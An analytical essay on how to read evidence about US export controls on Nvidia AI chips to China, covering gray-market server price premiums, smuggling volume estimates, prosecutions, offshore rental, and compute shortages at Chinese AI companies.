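Other observers found even higher figures for the same weeks. Shalev (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, relayed a Washington Post report that vendors were asking $3 million to $3.4 million in late November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Post that the same server cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Those figures put the Chinese price at 5 to almost 7 times the US price, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put it at 5 to 6 times. The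 exchange rate also affects the estimate. At the magazine's conversion rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 22 million yuan is about $3.3 million rather than $3 million, which would raise the range from 2.5–3.9 to 2.7–4.3.

Much of the disagreement is about which US price to use. A manufacturer's list price is for customers who wait in line, while a buyer in Shenzhen pays for a server he hopes to take away this week. The difference matters when chips are short everywhere. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November, Nvidia's interim chief executive expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. An American who wanted a server immediately might also have had to pay well above list price. Comparing two buyers who both want immediate delivery is fairer and gives a lower premium. An analyst who can't find a price for immediate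 delivery can still follow the trend by using the same comparison price throughout.

The two prices also have to be for the same server model. The Financial Times priced the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, at nearly $400,000 in the United States, whereas Reuters gave $550,000 two months earlier for B300 servers in general. Using the Financial Times price instead of the Reuters price raises the June premium from 2.1 to 2.9. That increase is larger than the change in the premium between April and June when both months are measured against $550,000.

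### How much of the rise came from the United States

In dollars, the Chinese price rose from about $570,000 to $3 million in a year, or 5.3 times. Since the Chinese price is the US price multiplied by the premium, the rise can be split between them. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, so that the two shares sum to 100%:

log of the rise in China = log of the rise in the United States + log of the rise in the premium

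The Chinese price rose by a factor of 5.3, which has a natural logarithm of about 1.67. If the US price rose from $500,000 to $770,000, a factor of 1.54, the logarithm is 0.43, or 26% of the Chinese figure. If it rose to $1.2 million, a factor of 2.4, the logarithm is 0.88, or 53%. So about a quarter to a half of the increase in China came from something that also affected American buyers, whom the controls don't restrict. With Chan's prices, the US share would be at most a tenth.

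If the US price had stayed at $500,000 while the premium rose as it did, the server would have cost between $1.25 million and $1.95 million in China in December. That would still be a large increase, but well below the $3 million in the headlines.

Early in the year, by contrast, most of the Chinese increase came from the premium. The US price rose only 10% between late 2025 and April, which accounts for about a sixth of the increase. The Reuters sources attributed the change to a smuggling case in which American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, in March. They said prices had been climbing since the start of the year and rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. The timing supports an effect from enforcement, but it was supplied by traders explaining their own prices.

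The date of a price also limits which rules could have caused it. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price at $2.8 million on November 9, a week before BIS announced its rule on remote access. The rule may have affected later prices, but it didn't cause the climb from $570,000 to $2.8 million, unless traders had been expecting it for months.

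### What a premium is made of

If trade were open, a premium could not last, because traders would buy servers in the United States and sell them in China until the prices differed only by shipping and tax. A lasting premium means that something is making it costly or impossible to move servers to where they sell for more, but it doesn't show what the obstacle is.

Economists have studied how the cost of breaking the law enters a price. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, modeled a market in which competing smugglers charge just enough to cover their costs, including the cost of being caught. In their model,

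price = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

where *c* is what the good would cost if it were legal, *A* is what the smuggler spends per unit to avoid detection, *F* is the money value of the punishment per unit, and θ is the odds of being caught, meaning the probability of being caught divided by the probability of getting through. The formula uses odds because the servers that arrive have to pay for those that don't. If the authorities seize one server in ten, every nine deliveries must cover the cost of one loss.

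In an invented example, a server costs $550,000, hiding it costs $50,000, and the smuggler counts the punishment for each seized server as a further $500,000. If the authorities catch 10% of servers, θ is 0.11 and the price is $722,000, a premium of 1.3. If they catch 30%, θ is 0.43 and the price is $1.07 million, a premium of 1.9. Tripling the chance of being caught would therefore raise the premium to roughly the level Reuters found in April, even if smugglers could still deliver every server customers would buy at that price.

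The December price of $3 million is much harder to explain this way. With the same avoidance cost and punishment, the authorities would have to catch half of all servers to push the price that high if the US price were $1.2 million, and 62% if it were $770,000. If they caught 30%, smugglers would have to regard each seizure as costing them $2.8 million to $4.3 million on top of the lost hardware. Smugglers risk prison, so this isn't impossible, but a simpler explanation is that the model's assumption of free entry fails because few people can get hold of the servers.

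There is some evidence for that. 财经杂志 described an August indictment of nine people by Taiwanese prosecutors, who said that a buyer of these servers must be on Nvidia's approved list and declare their intended use, and that an order of eight or more triggers a site inspection. When only a handful of firms can pass those checks and are willing to divert servers, they can charge whatever the most eager Chinese customers will pay. The price then includes a scarcity profit on top of any payment for risk. The magazine found that the large profits went to transfer companies outside China, while individual brokers in Shenzhen earned little or nothing.

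Scarcity and risk have different implications for the controls. A payment for risk raises the cost of each server, but buyers who can afford it still get as many as they want. A scarcity profit exists only because buyers want more servers at the going price than smugglers can bring. A100 prices help show which is at work. Traders told the Financial Times that a server with this 2020 chip had gone from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. Many A100s have been in China since before the controls began, and their owners can sell them to other Chinese companies within the country, so harsher penalties for smuggling don't make those sales riskier. If the price tripled anyway, it was probably because computing power was scarce and buyers who couldn't get new chips were bidding for old ones. In the report that 方 summarized, Shenzhen dealers said that B300 servers were out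 of stock and customers were turning to the H200, the H100 and even the A100.

The usual increase in A100 server prices was probably less than threefold, because "as much as" 600,000 yuan is the top of a range, while 200,000 seems to have been a typical price. Memory had also become more expensive worldwide, which makes any working server more valuable. Nobody can calculate a premium for used A100 servers without an American price for them at the same two dates.

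Tax is a smaller part of the price and easier to overlook. Ordinary goods entering mainland China from Hong Kong carry a 13% value-added tax. A buyer who pays it and compares the total with an American price that excludes tax would therefore normally see a premium of 1.13, which is almost exactly the premium of late 2025. A premium of 1.1 is not evidence of scarcity, even though some smuggled servers surely avoid the tax and it isn't always clear whether quotes include it.

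The missing warranty, by contrast, should lower the price buyers are willing to pay, since Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. If a buyer pays $1 million for a smuggled server and expects to spend $100,000 on repairs that Nvidia would otherwise have covered, the server costs him $1.1 million. Against a US price of $550,000, his effective premium is 2.0, not the quoted 1.8. The quoted premium therefore understates the harm by the value of the warranty.

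### Booming demand and Beijing's own barriers

Chinese demand for computing power grew quickly in early 2026. Morgan Stanley estimated, in a note cited in the Reuters report, that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (the amount of text AI models process) rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later. Three Chinese developers reported that usage in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level. Companies growing that fast would bid more for servers even if American enforcement had not changed.

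A high premium is evidence that a barrier is costing Chinese buyers money, whatever the level of demand. Without a barrier, higher demand in China would draw in more servers and raise prices everywhere by a similar amount, leaving the premium near 1. Demand can hold the premium up only because a barrier keeps the extra servers out. A *rising* premium is much weaker evidence that the barrier has become harder to cross, because higher demand raises the premium even when the barrier hasn't changed. An analyst can therefore use the level of the premium to judge whether the controls as a whole have an effect, but must estimate how much of the change in the premium came from demand to judge whether a single step, such as the March prosecution, worked.

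Beijing also restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy. Chinese customs officers blocked the H200 at the border after Washington had approved its export, and companies that would have bought it legally looked for B300s instead. Reuters listed uncertainty over the H200 among the reasons for the B300's price increase. If Washington dropped its restrictions and Beijing kept its own, Chinese buyers would still pay some premium, and that part of the premium can't be counted as an effect of American policy.

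American policy can also raise the premium by lowering prices outside China. After BIS announced the remote-access rule, sellers there offered thousands of B300s that, according to Stan, had been meant for data centers serving Chinese customers. If such sales lower prices, the premium rises without any Chinese buyer paying more. A worldwide price increase has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of being caught, doubling the US price to $1.1 million lowers the premium from 1.9 to 1.7, because the smuggler's other costs don't double with it. A reader could wrongly infer from this drop that enforcement had relaxed, when the authorities are catching just as many servers as before.

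### Many sales or few

A premium is the extra cost of each server. To learn how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, an analyst also needs to know how many servers they went without, which depends on how strongly buyers react to price. Economists measure this reaction by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%.

Buyers in a hypothetical market would purchase 10,000 servers at $500,000 each, for a total of $5 billion. If the premium rises to 2 and the elasticity is −0.5, they still buy about 7,100 servers, losing 29% of the computing power they wanted and spending $7.1 billion. At the same premium but with an elasticity of −1.5, they buy only 3,500 servers, lose 65% of the computing power, and spend $3.5 billion.

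| | No restriction | Premium 2, elasticity −0.5 | Premium 2, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers bought | 10,000 | 7,100 | 3,500 |
| Total spending | $5 billion | $7.1 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Computing power lost | None | 29% | 65% |

The value of the smuggling trade is a poor guide to whether a restriction works, because it can grow while the number of smuggled servers falls. Becker and colleagues proved that for any illegal good whose buyers don't react much to price, tougher enforcement reduces consumption but draws more money into the trade. They also found that smugglers who escape capture earn more when punishments become harsher, because the market price rises to compensate every smuggler for the risk of punishment, but only those caught are punished. A restriction may therefore be working even when smugglers are getting rich or the trade reaches a record value.

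Earlier prices from China show the opposite case. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* recounts a 2024 Financial Times finding that data centers in China were renting out Nvidia chips for less than American ones charged. That makes it hard to argue that the controls were making computing power scarce for those customers. Arpu's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 a server with eight H200s sold for around $250,000 in China, only modestly above the world price, and some sellers offered to deliver hundreds within a month. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* put the markup on the B200, the B300's predecessor, at 50% that year, with more than $1 billion worth arriving in three months. Chinese companies were paying a substantial surcharge but still getting the chips in large quantities.

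By June 2026 the discount on renting had gone, according to a new Financial Times survey that found rents inside China matched or exceeded American ones. Tom's Hardware attributed the earlier discount to abundant smuggled supply. Rents are better evidence of a change than the server quotes, because a data center has to find a customer who will keep paying every month, and because the Financial Times had made the same comparison two years before.

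A high premium with few sales can mean that thousands of companies want servers and smugglers can deliver only dozens. It can also mean that most companies have enough computing power from stockpiles, Chinese chips and rented data centers, while a few that need a B300 on their own premises will pay very high prices. Suppose 50 servers sell in a month at five times the US price. The restriction is severe if 5,000 other buyers went without, but if only 50 buyers wanted a server and all of them got one, it has cost those companies about $110 million in markups and left the rest of the industry unaffected. Because the price and the number of sales are the same in both cases, the analyst has to find out whether the companies that didn't buy gave up or never needed a server.

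### Asking prices and sale prices

Nearly every number in the price series is something a trader told a journalist. The October investigation by 财经杂志 describes how such numbers arise. It followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He went to a hotel where he had been told an owner was staying and found 40 or 50 people in the lobby and on the street, all of them brokers too. After two months he had sold no servers. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the trade.

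If 50 brokers in one lobby repeat the same offer, a journalist who interviews ten of them learns at most one price. The offer may not correspond to a real server. One owner would sell the machine in his warehouse only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery, a condition that a quoted price would not show. Some buyers were fake too. A man who claimed to want a B300 used a forged bank record as proof of his wealth. The brokers' fees, at least, are too small to distort prices. The broker negotiated a fee of about 33,500 yuan, or 0.2% of the September price.

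The magazine also saw a purchase contract priced far below the quotes. On September 8, a company agreed to buy B300 servers for 10.3 million yuan each, including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. People in the trade said servers for immediate delivery were then priced at more than 15 million yuan. The contract price is 2.8 times the $550,000 factory price, and the quotes are 4.1 times that price.

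The price of a server certain to be delivered was probably between 10.3 million and 15 million yuan. The 10.3 million price was too low because it bought only a promise of delivery, which the seller had good reason to break. The contract's penalty for selling the server to someone else was 30%, or 3.1 million yuan. If the seller could get 15 million for it, he would still make 1.6 million more by refunding the buyer and paying the penalty than by honoring the contract. The broker believed that many of the servers on the spot market came from broken contracts of this kind. The 15 million price may have been more than buyers would actually pay.

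Asking prices usually exceed sale prices because sellers leave room to bargain. In a severe shortage, however, asking prices can be too low. Once dealers run out of servers, nobody can buy at the last quoted price, and buyers must pay more or go without. The evidence of such a shortage in late 2026 is mixed. 方 reported that B300s had sold out in Shenzhen, but a week earlier the Washington Post's reporters had found vendors offering them without much difficulty. Both reports could be true if many of those vendors had nothing to deliver.

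Records of completed deals avoid most of these problems. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that one trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of a $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, or under $51,500 per chip. Court files and tax records could supply more prices, but they come out months or years late. In the meantime, an analyst should probably treat the quotes as an upper estimate of what buyers pay while any stock remains, and give much more weight to large changes than to small ones. A rise from 4 million yuan to 22 million is too big for bargaining habits to explain, while the 7% rise from $2.8 million on November 9 to $3 million in early December is small enough to be noise.

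### The test from the drug trade

Researchers have asked whether tougher enforcement raises the price of illegal drugs. *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 article by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, set out the standard theory. Dealers seek profit, so they pass on the cost of seized drugs to their customers. They also charge for the risk of prison and violence, much as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do similar work in safety. If the theory is right, more enforcement should lead to higher prices.

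Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, tested this by comparing 25 years of American data on imprisonment for drug offenses with the prices of cocaine and heroin, adjusted for inflation and purity. Purity matters because dealers can raise the price by diluting the drug. If a $100 gram is half cocaine, the buyer pays $200 per pure gram. Between 1985 and 2005, the adjusted price of cocaine fell by three quarters, even though they judged it plausible that a seller's risk of prison had more than quintupled.

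Demand probably shrank, but the two researchers considered this and concluded that the puzzle remained. They still thought the original theory described the long run, but argued that other forces can outweigh it for years, especially while a market is growing quickly or adjusting to a shock. Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the wider literature in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* They also found that prohibition keeps prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but that there is little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure pushes them up further. They cautioned that the studies are few and have serious methodological problems.

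Neither a high nor a low gray-market price is enough to show how strictly officials are enforcing chip restrictions. Cocaine prices fell after 1985 while police were locking up more dealers than ever, so an analyst who watched only prices would have wrongly concluded that the police were giving up. Similarly, a low premium on chips in 2024 didn't prove that American officials were idle, although it did show that their efforts were not making chips expensive.

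However, enforcement should affect the price of chips more visibly than the price of cocaine. Reuter and Kleiman expected greater risks for importers to have only a modest effect on what drug users pay, because most of the retail price builds up after the drug has entered the country. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that prices in producing countries are just 1% to 2% of those in rich countries, so even a fivefold increase at the source hardly changes what the user pays. In late 2025, the US price made up almost 90% of what a Chinese buyer paid for a B300 server, and in December 2026 it was still 26% to 40%. A server passes through few hands and arrives whole, so the smuggler passes almost all of any added cost on to the customer.

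Supply also recovers more easily in the drug trade. When one country destroys its coca fields, farmers elsewhere plant more. Every B300 comes from Nvidia, so smugglers can't replace lost supply by finding another producer. This may be why the price histories differ. Caulkins and Reuter found occasional spikes in the price of cocaine, none very large or longer than a few quarters. The Chinese price of a B300 server has risen at every reading for about a year, and even on the most cautious of the December figures, the premium has more than doubled. A temporary disruption of smuggling routes would not normally raise prices for that long, so the likely cause is a lasting shortage, fast-growing demand, or both.

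## Reading smuggling volumes and offshore rental

Smuggling shows that the restriction has taken away something Chinese companies want, because they would not pay extra for a server without a warranty if they could lawfully get something they liked just as much. But every smuggled server that arrives is also one that the restriction failed to stop, so supporters and critics of the controls can cite the same shipment.

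Smuggling doesn't rise steadily with the strength of a restriction. There would be none if buyers could get equally good chips elsewhere or if nobody could get a server through. A very small trade could therefore mean that the restriction blocks almost everything or that it is pointless. To tell which, analysts have to compare the trade with everything else buyers can get.

### Smuggled chips as a share of supply

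The table shows three ways a restriction could affect a hypothetical country that would otherwise have acquired a million chips in a year.

| | Legal and domestic chips | Smuggled chips | Total | Smuggled share | Shortfall from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 600,000 | 50,000 | 650,000 | 8% | 35% |
| Large leak | 600,000 | 350,000 | 950,000 | 37% | 5% |
| Little legal supply | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% | 80% |

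When the country gets 600,000 chips from lawful sources, whether the restriction is working depends on the smuggled share. At 8%, the restriction has cut the country's chip supply by a third, and smuggling is mostly a sign of how much buyers want the missing chips. At 37%, smugglers have replaced almost all the missing chips, and the restriction does little except raise prices. But a high share can also occur when a restriction is working. In the last row, smugglers supply half of all chips, yet the country is much worse off than in the other two cases because the restriction has removed most of the legal supply.

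### What the estimates rest on

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, expected little smuggling at first. They guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China in 2023 (CNAS 2023). In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources told him of large H100 operations by early 2024. BIS announced in October 2023 that sales of the A800 and H800, the closest legal substitutes, would end. The timing suggests that buyers turned to smugglers when they lost an alternative they liked, although demand for AI chips was growing quickly everywhere at the time.

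CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the computing power for training models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and records the spread of results. The simulation included small shell companies that buy from resellers and larger front companies that order in bulk, and the number and size of these operations were based on news reports where possible.

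CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several can advertise the same batch, as the brokers in the Shenzhen hotel lobby did with B300 servers.

Later estimates use H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the unit as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

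Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

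The export-side figure depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If they are 25% of the trade, the total is 600,000. If they are 10%, it is 1.5 million, and if they are 80%, it is about 190,000. Varying this assumption alone produces nearly the whole range that Epoch AI found on the export side, from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

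| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The figures in the table come from a comparison by Epoch AI, which says that ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS number for 2024 and that its own ranges for sellers and sales volumes came largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, the error would have carried over into the two later estimates.

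Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on arrests or brokers' accounts. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices Epoch AI used for the two largest smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, close to a third of Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, from Malaysia alone. The gap could also have innocent causes, since customs offices often disagree about a shipment's origin or value, and not every server contains restricted chips.

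Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The smuggled share of the total is then about 35% at the median, 19% at the low end and 57% at the high end. Even an exact share wouldn't show how much computing power the controls denied China, because that depends on how much it would have had without them. At the median, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in total. If it would have had 2.5 million without the controls, they reduced its computing power by about a quarter; if it would have had 5 million, they reduced it by more than 60%.

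Volumes also help interpret prices. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, yet the premium on a B300 server was only about 1.1 at the end of 2025. Smugglers apparently had little trouble expanding to meet demand. The premium rose steeply in 2026, but the volume estimates end in 2025. If fewer chips arrived in 2026, smuggling probably became harder. If more arrived, Chinese demand must have grown faster than supply.

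### Why arrests are a poor measure of traffic

The number of smuggled servers that investigators find depends on both how many are smuggled and what share they detect, so it can rise while smuggling falls. If smugglers move 10,000 servers in one year and investigators detect 5% of them, they find 500. If smugglers move 5,000 the next year and investigators detect 20%, they find 1,000.

Detection depends heavily on money and staff. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, still found BIS struggling with a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency for 2027, up from $191 million in 2025. If Congress provides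 the money, BIS could detect many more cases even if smuggling doesn't increase.

The largest case is against Supermicro's co-founder and two other men. An unnamed Southeast Asian firm bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and headlines give that total as the size of the smuggling scheme. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives a figure only for the servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. The indictment also alleges that most of the firm's orders ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumed that smugglers delivered between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

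Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of three defendants, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027 and that another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. The third, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that smuggling took place, because he had strong reason to deny it, but it doesn't establish how many servers arrived.

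The case may also show who was short of chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who named Alibaba as one of several final customers, a claim nobody has proved in court. If it is true, even one of China's largest technology companies preferred smuggled servers to what it could buy lawfully.

Investigators have much less evidence on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments say their investigation began in 2024 and included an in-person check in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six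 other companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any had occurred.

Megaspeed says it obeys American export rules. Singapore is still investigating the company, but the country's prime minister said the authorities had released Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, because they found no basis to prosecute her, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Epoch AI nevertheless included 50,000 Megaspeed chips in its list of alleged cases, which is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI allowed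 that none may have gone to China.

Megaspeed and Supermicro together account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on that list. If investigators had missed those two companies, they would have found only about a tenth as much smuggling, even though the same number of chips would have reached China.

Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges on August 24, 2026 over servers with B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported nine defendants, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, most of them through other countries, and another 56 never left Taiwan. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants.

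Court cases make the authorities look more successful than they are, because undetected servers are missing from the count. Of the 130 smuggled servers that prosecutors know about, 56 (43%) did not get through. If smugglers in Taiwan had sent 1,000 others without anyone noticing, the true share stopped would be 5%.

Arrests also come long after the shipments. The Supermicro charges, announced in March 2026, cover purchases made in 2024 and 2025. Politics affects prosecutions too. In a Texas case described in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, President Trump announced within hours of the charges that he would allow H200 sales to China, and the judge later postponed the trial indefinitely. A government negotiating to sell a chip has less reason to pursue the people who smuggled it, regardless of how many chips they smuggled.

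By November, with the Megaspeed affair in the news, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* was reporting charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. More cases will probably follow as governments pay more attention. Because these cases will mostly reveal past smuggling, an analyst should use them to raise the minimum estimate of smuggling for the years when the servers moved, not to estimate current volumes.

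### Renting abroad instead of smuggling

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting them in data centers outside China, many of which were in Southeast Asia. The 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad applied to taking delivery of chips, not to renting time on chips that someone else owned. Epoch AI described these rentals as generally permitted, subject to limits on how customers used the chips and checks against sanctions lists. But the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* said the vast data centers that Chinese companies had built in the region were in a "legal gray area", separate from illegal smuggling networks.

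How much computing power Chinese companies rented is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* bases its lower bound on journalists' reports of Chinese rentals and its upper bound on all the capacity available to rent. It estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents American companies sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent worldwide. Customers from every country share that capacity, so Chinese companies can have used only part of it. If they rented 7% of it, they obtained as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

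Counting rented chips also lowers the smuggled share, because the 35% figure covers only chips inside China. If Chinese companies rented another 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad, smuggled chips made up 28% of the total they could use, or 17% if they rented 2 million.

A fall in smuggling may mean only that buyers have moved to rental. Suppose a company uses 600 smuggled servers and rents another 400 in Malaysia. Smuggling becomes riskier, and a year later the company uses 200 smuggled servers and rents 900. An analyst who counts only smuggled servers sees a drop of two thirds and concludes that enforcement is working, although the company's computing power has grown by 10%. Enforcement has had some effect, since the company would presumably have switched earlier if renting more had been cheaper or more convenient, but it has not made computing power scarce.

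The shift from smuggling to rental gives Washington more control. A smuggled server keeps running whatever Washington does next, while a new rule can end a rental contract, as the November 2026 rule was meant to do. Renting was never a full substitute for companies that cannot send their data abroad, because of Chinese law or their own caution, and so need chips inside China. Smuggling that continued while rental was cheap and lawful probably served these companies, or buyers who feared losing access later.

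The same chips can also move from one category to the other. Megaspeed's chips count as rental if they stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers over a network, but as smuggling if someone shipped them to China. Until investigators establish where the missing 50,000 chips are, nobody can say which total they belong in.

### The Soviet precedent

American analysts faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. In 1982, the US government published a report on Soviet efforts to get around these controls, followed in 1985 by an expanded version, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The 1985 report described how a Soviet commission collected requests from the weapons industries and passed them to intelligence services and trade officials, who obtained thousands of pieces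 of equipment and many more documents each year. Much of this detail is thought to have come from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave secret files to French intelligence.

The requests were good evidence that Soviet engineers lacked technology they wanted. They came from internal files no outsider was supposed to read, so the engineers had no reason to mislead Washington in them. The Soviet estimates of how much money the program saved deserve less trust, since the agencies that ran it wanted to look useful to their superiors.

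The files did not show that the controls were what kept the technology from Soviet engineers. No Western government would have sold the Soviets missile designs under any trade policy, so spies would have gone after those anyway, and many of the documents they collected were open to the public. The size of the effort did not show that the controls had failed, either. Soviet computer makers copied IBM machines for years and remained well behind, which could mean that the controls kept the best technology out of reach or that Soviet factories could not make good use of what they got. The Reagan administration, which published the reports, wanted tighter controls and could use the same evidence to argue both that controls were necessary and that the existing ones were letting technology through.

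The volume smuggled matters more for AI chips than it did for much of what the Soviet Union acquired. A stolen design could improve every weapon that a factory built from it, so one success could undo years of enforcement. A smuggled B300 adds only one chip's computing power, because Chinese factories cannot yet copy it. Smugglers would have to bring in a million chips to make up for a shortage of a million, so American enforcers can limit the damage even if they stop only some of them.

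## Reading shortages at Chinese AI companies

A Chinese AI company that runs short of computing power has to disappoint somebody, for example by refusing new customers, letting its service slow down, raising prices or postponing its next model. Unlike buyers of smuggled servers, who hide what they do, the company has to tell its customers about most of these changes, so outsiders can learn of them within hours.

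### Turning paying customers away

Zhipu, a Beijing developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025. Demand soon overwhelmed its servers. The company announced on the messaging app WeChat that it was limiting new sign-ups for its coding assistant to 20% of their existing level. China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product* adds that existing users had run into performance problems and that Zhipu promised to crack down on "malicious" use.

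Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, within days of releasing Kimi K3, a model that beat the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on some tests. The company said that two days of demand had pushed it close to its capacity limits. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "Our GPUs are feeling it." Existing subscribers kept their access, though many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

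Both companies were almost certainly short of computing power, because refusing customers would be an expensive way to mislead analysts in Washington. If 5,000 people a day had been buying a plan worth $100 a year, capping sales at 20% of that number would cost the seller $400,000 in sales every day. Some of those people would come back later, and a waiting list is good publicity, so the cost would be lower than that, but still high.

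The shortages were partly a result of the low prices these companies had chosen, however. A company with too many customers can charge more, as Zhipu did in February. Li and Cash reported for Reuters that it raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers, citing a rapid increase in users. Chinese developers mostly charge far less than American ones. In April DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (pieces of text) of output from its best model, when OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25.

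The dates also make it hard to credit a particular American rule. Zhipu's cap came at about the time Washington was relaxing its H200 policy. No new chip rule preceded Moonshot's pause, though prosecutors had put pressure on smugglers since March. Both notices followed the launch of a popular model. The notices may reflect the combined effect of all the controls since 2022, but they can't show that any one control worked.

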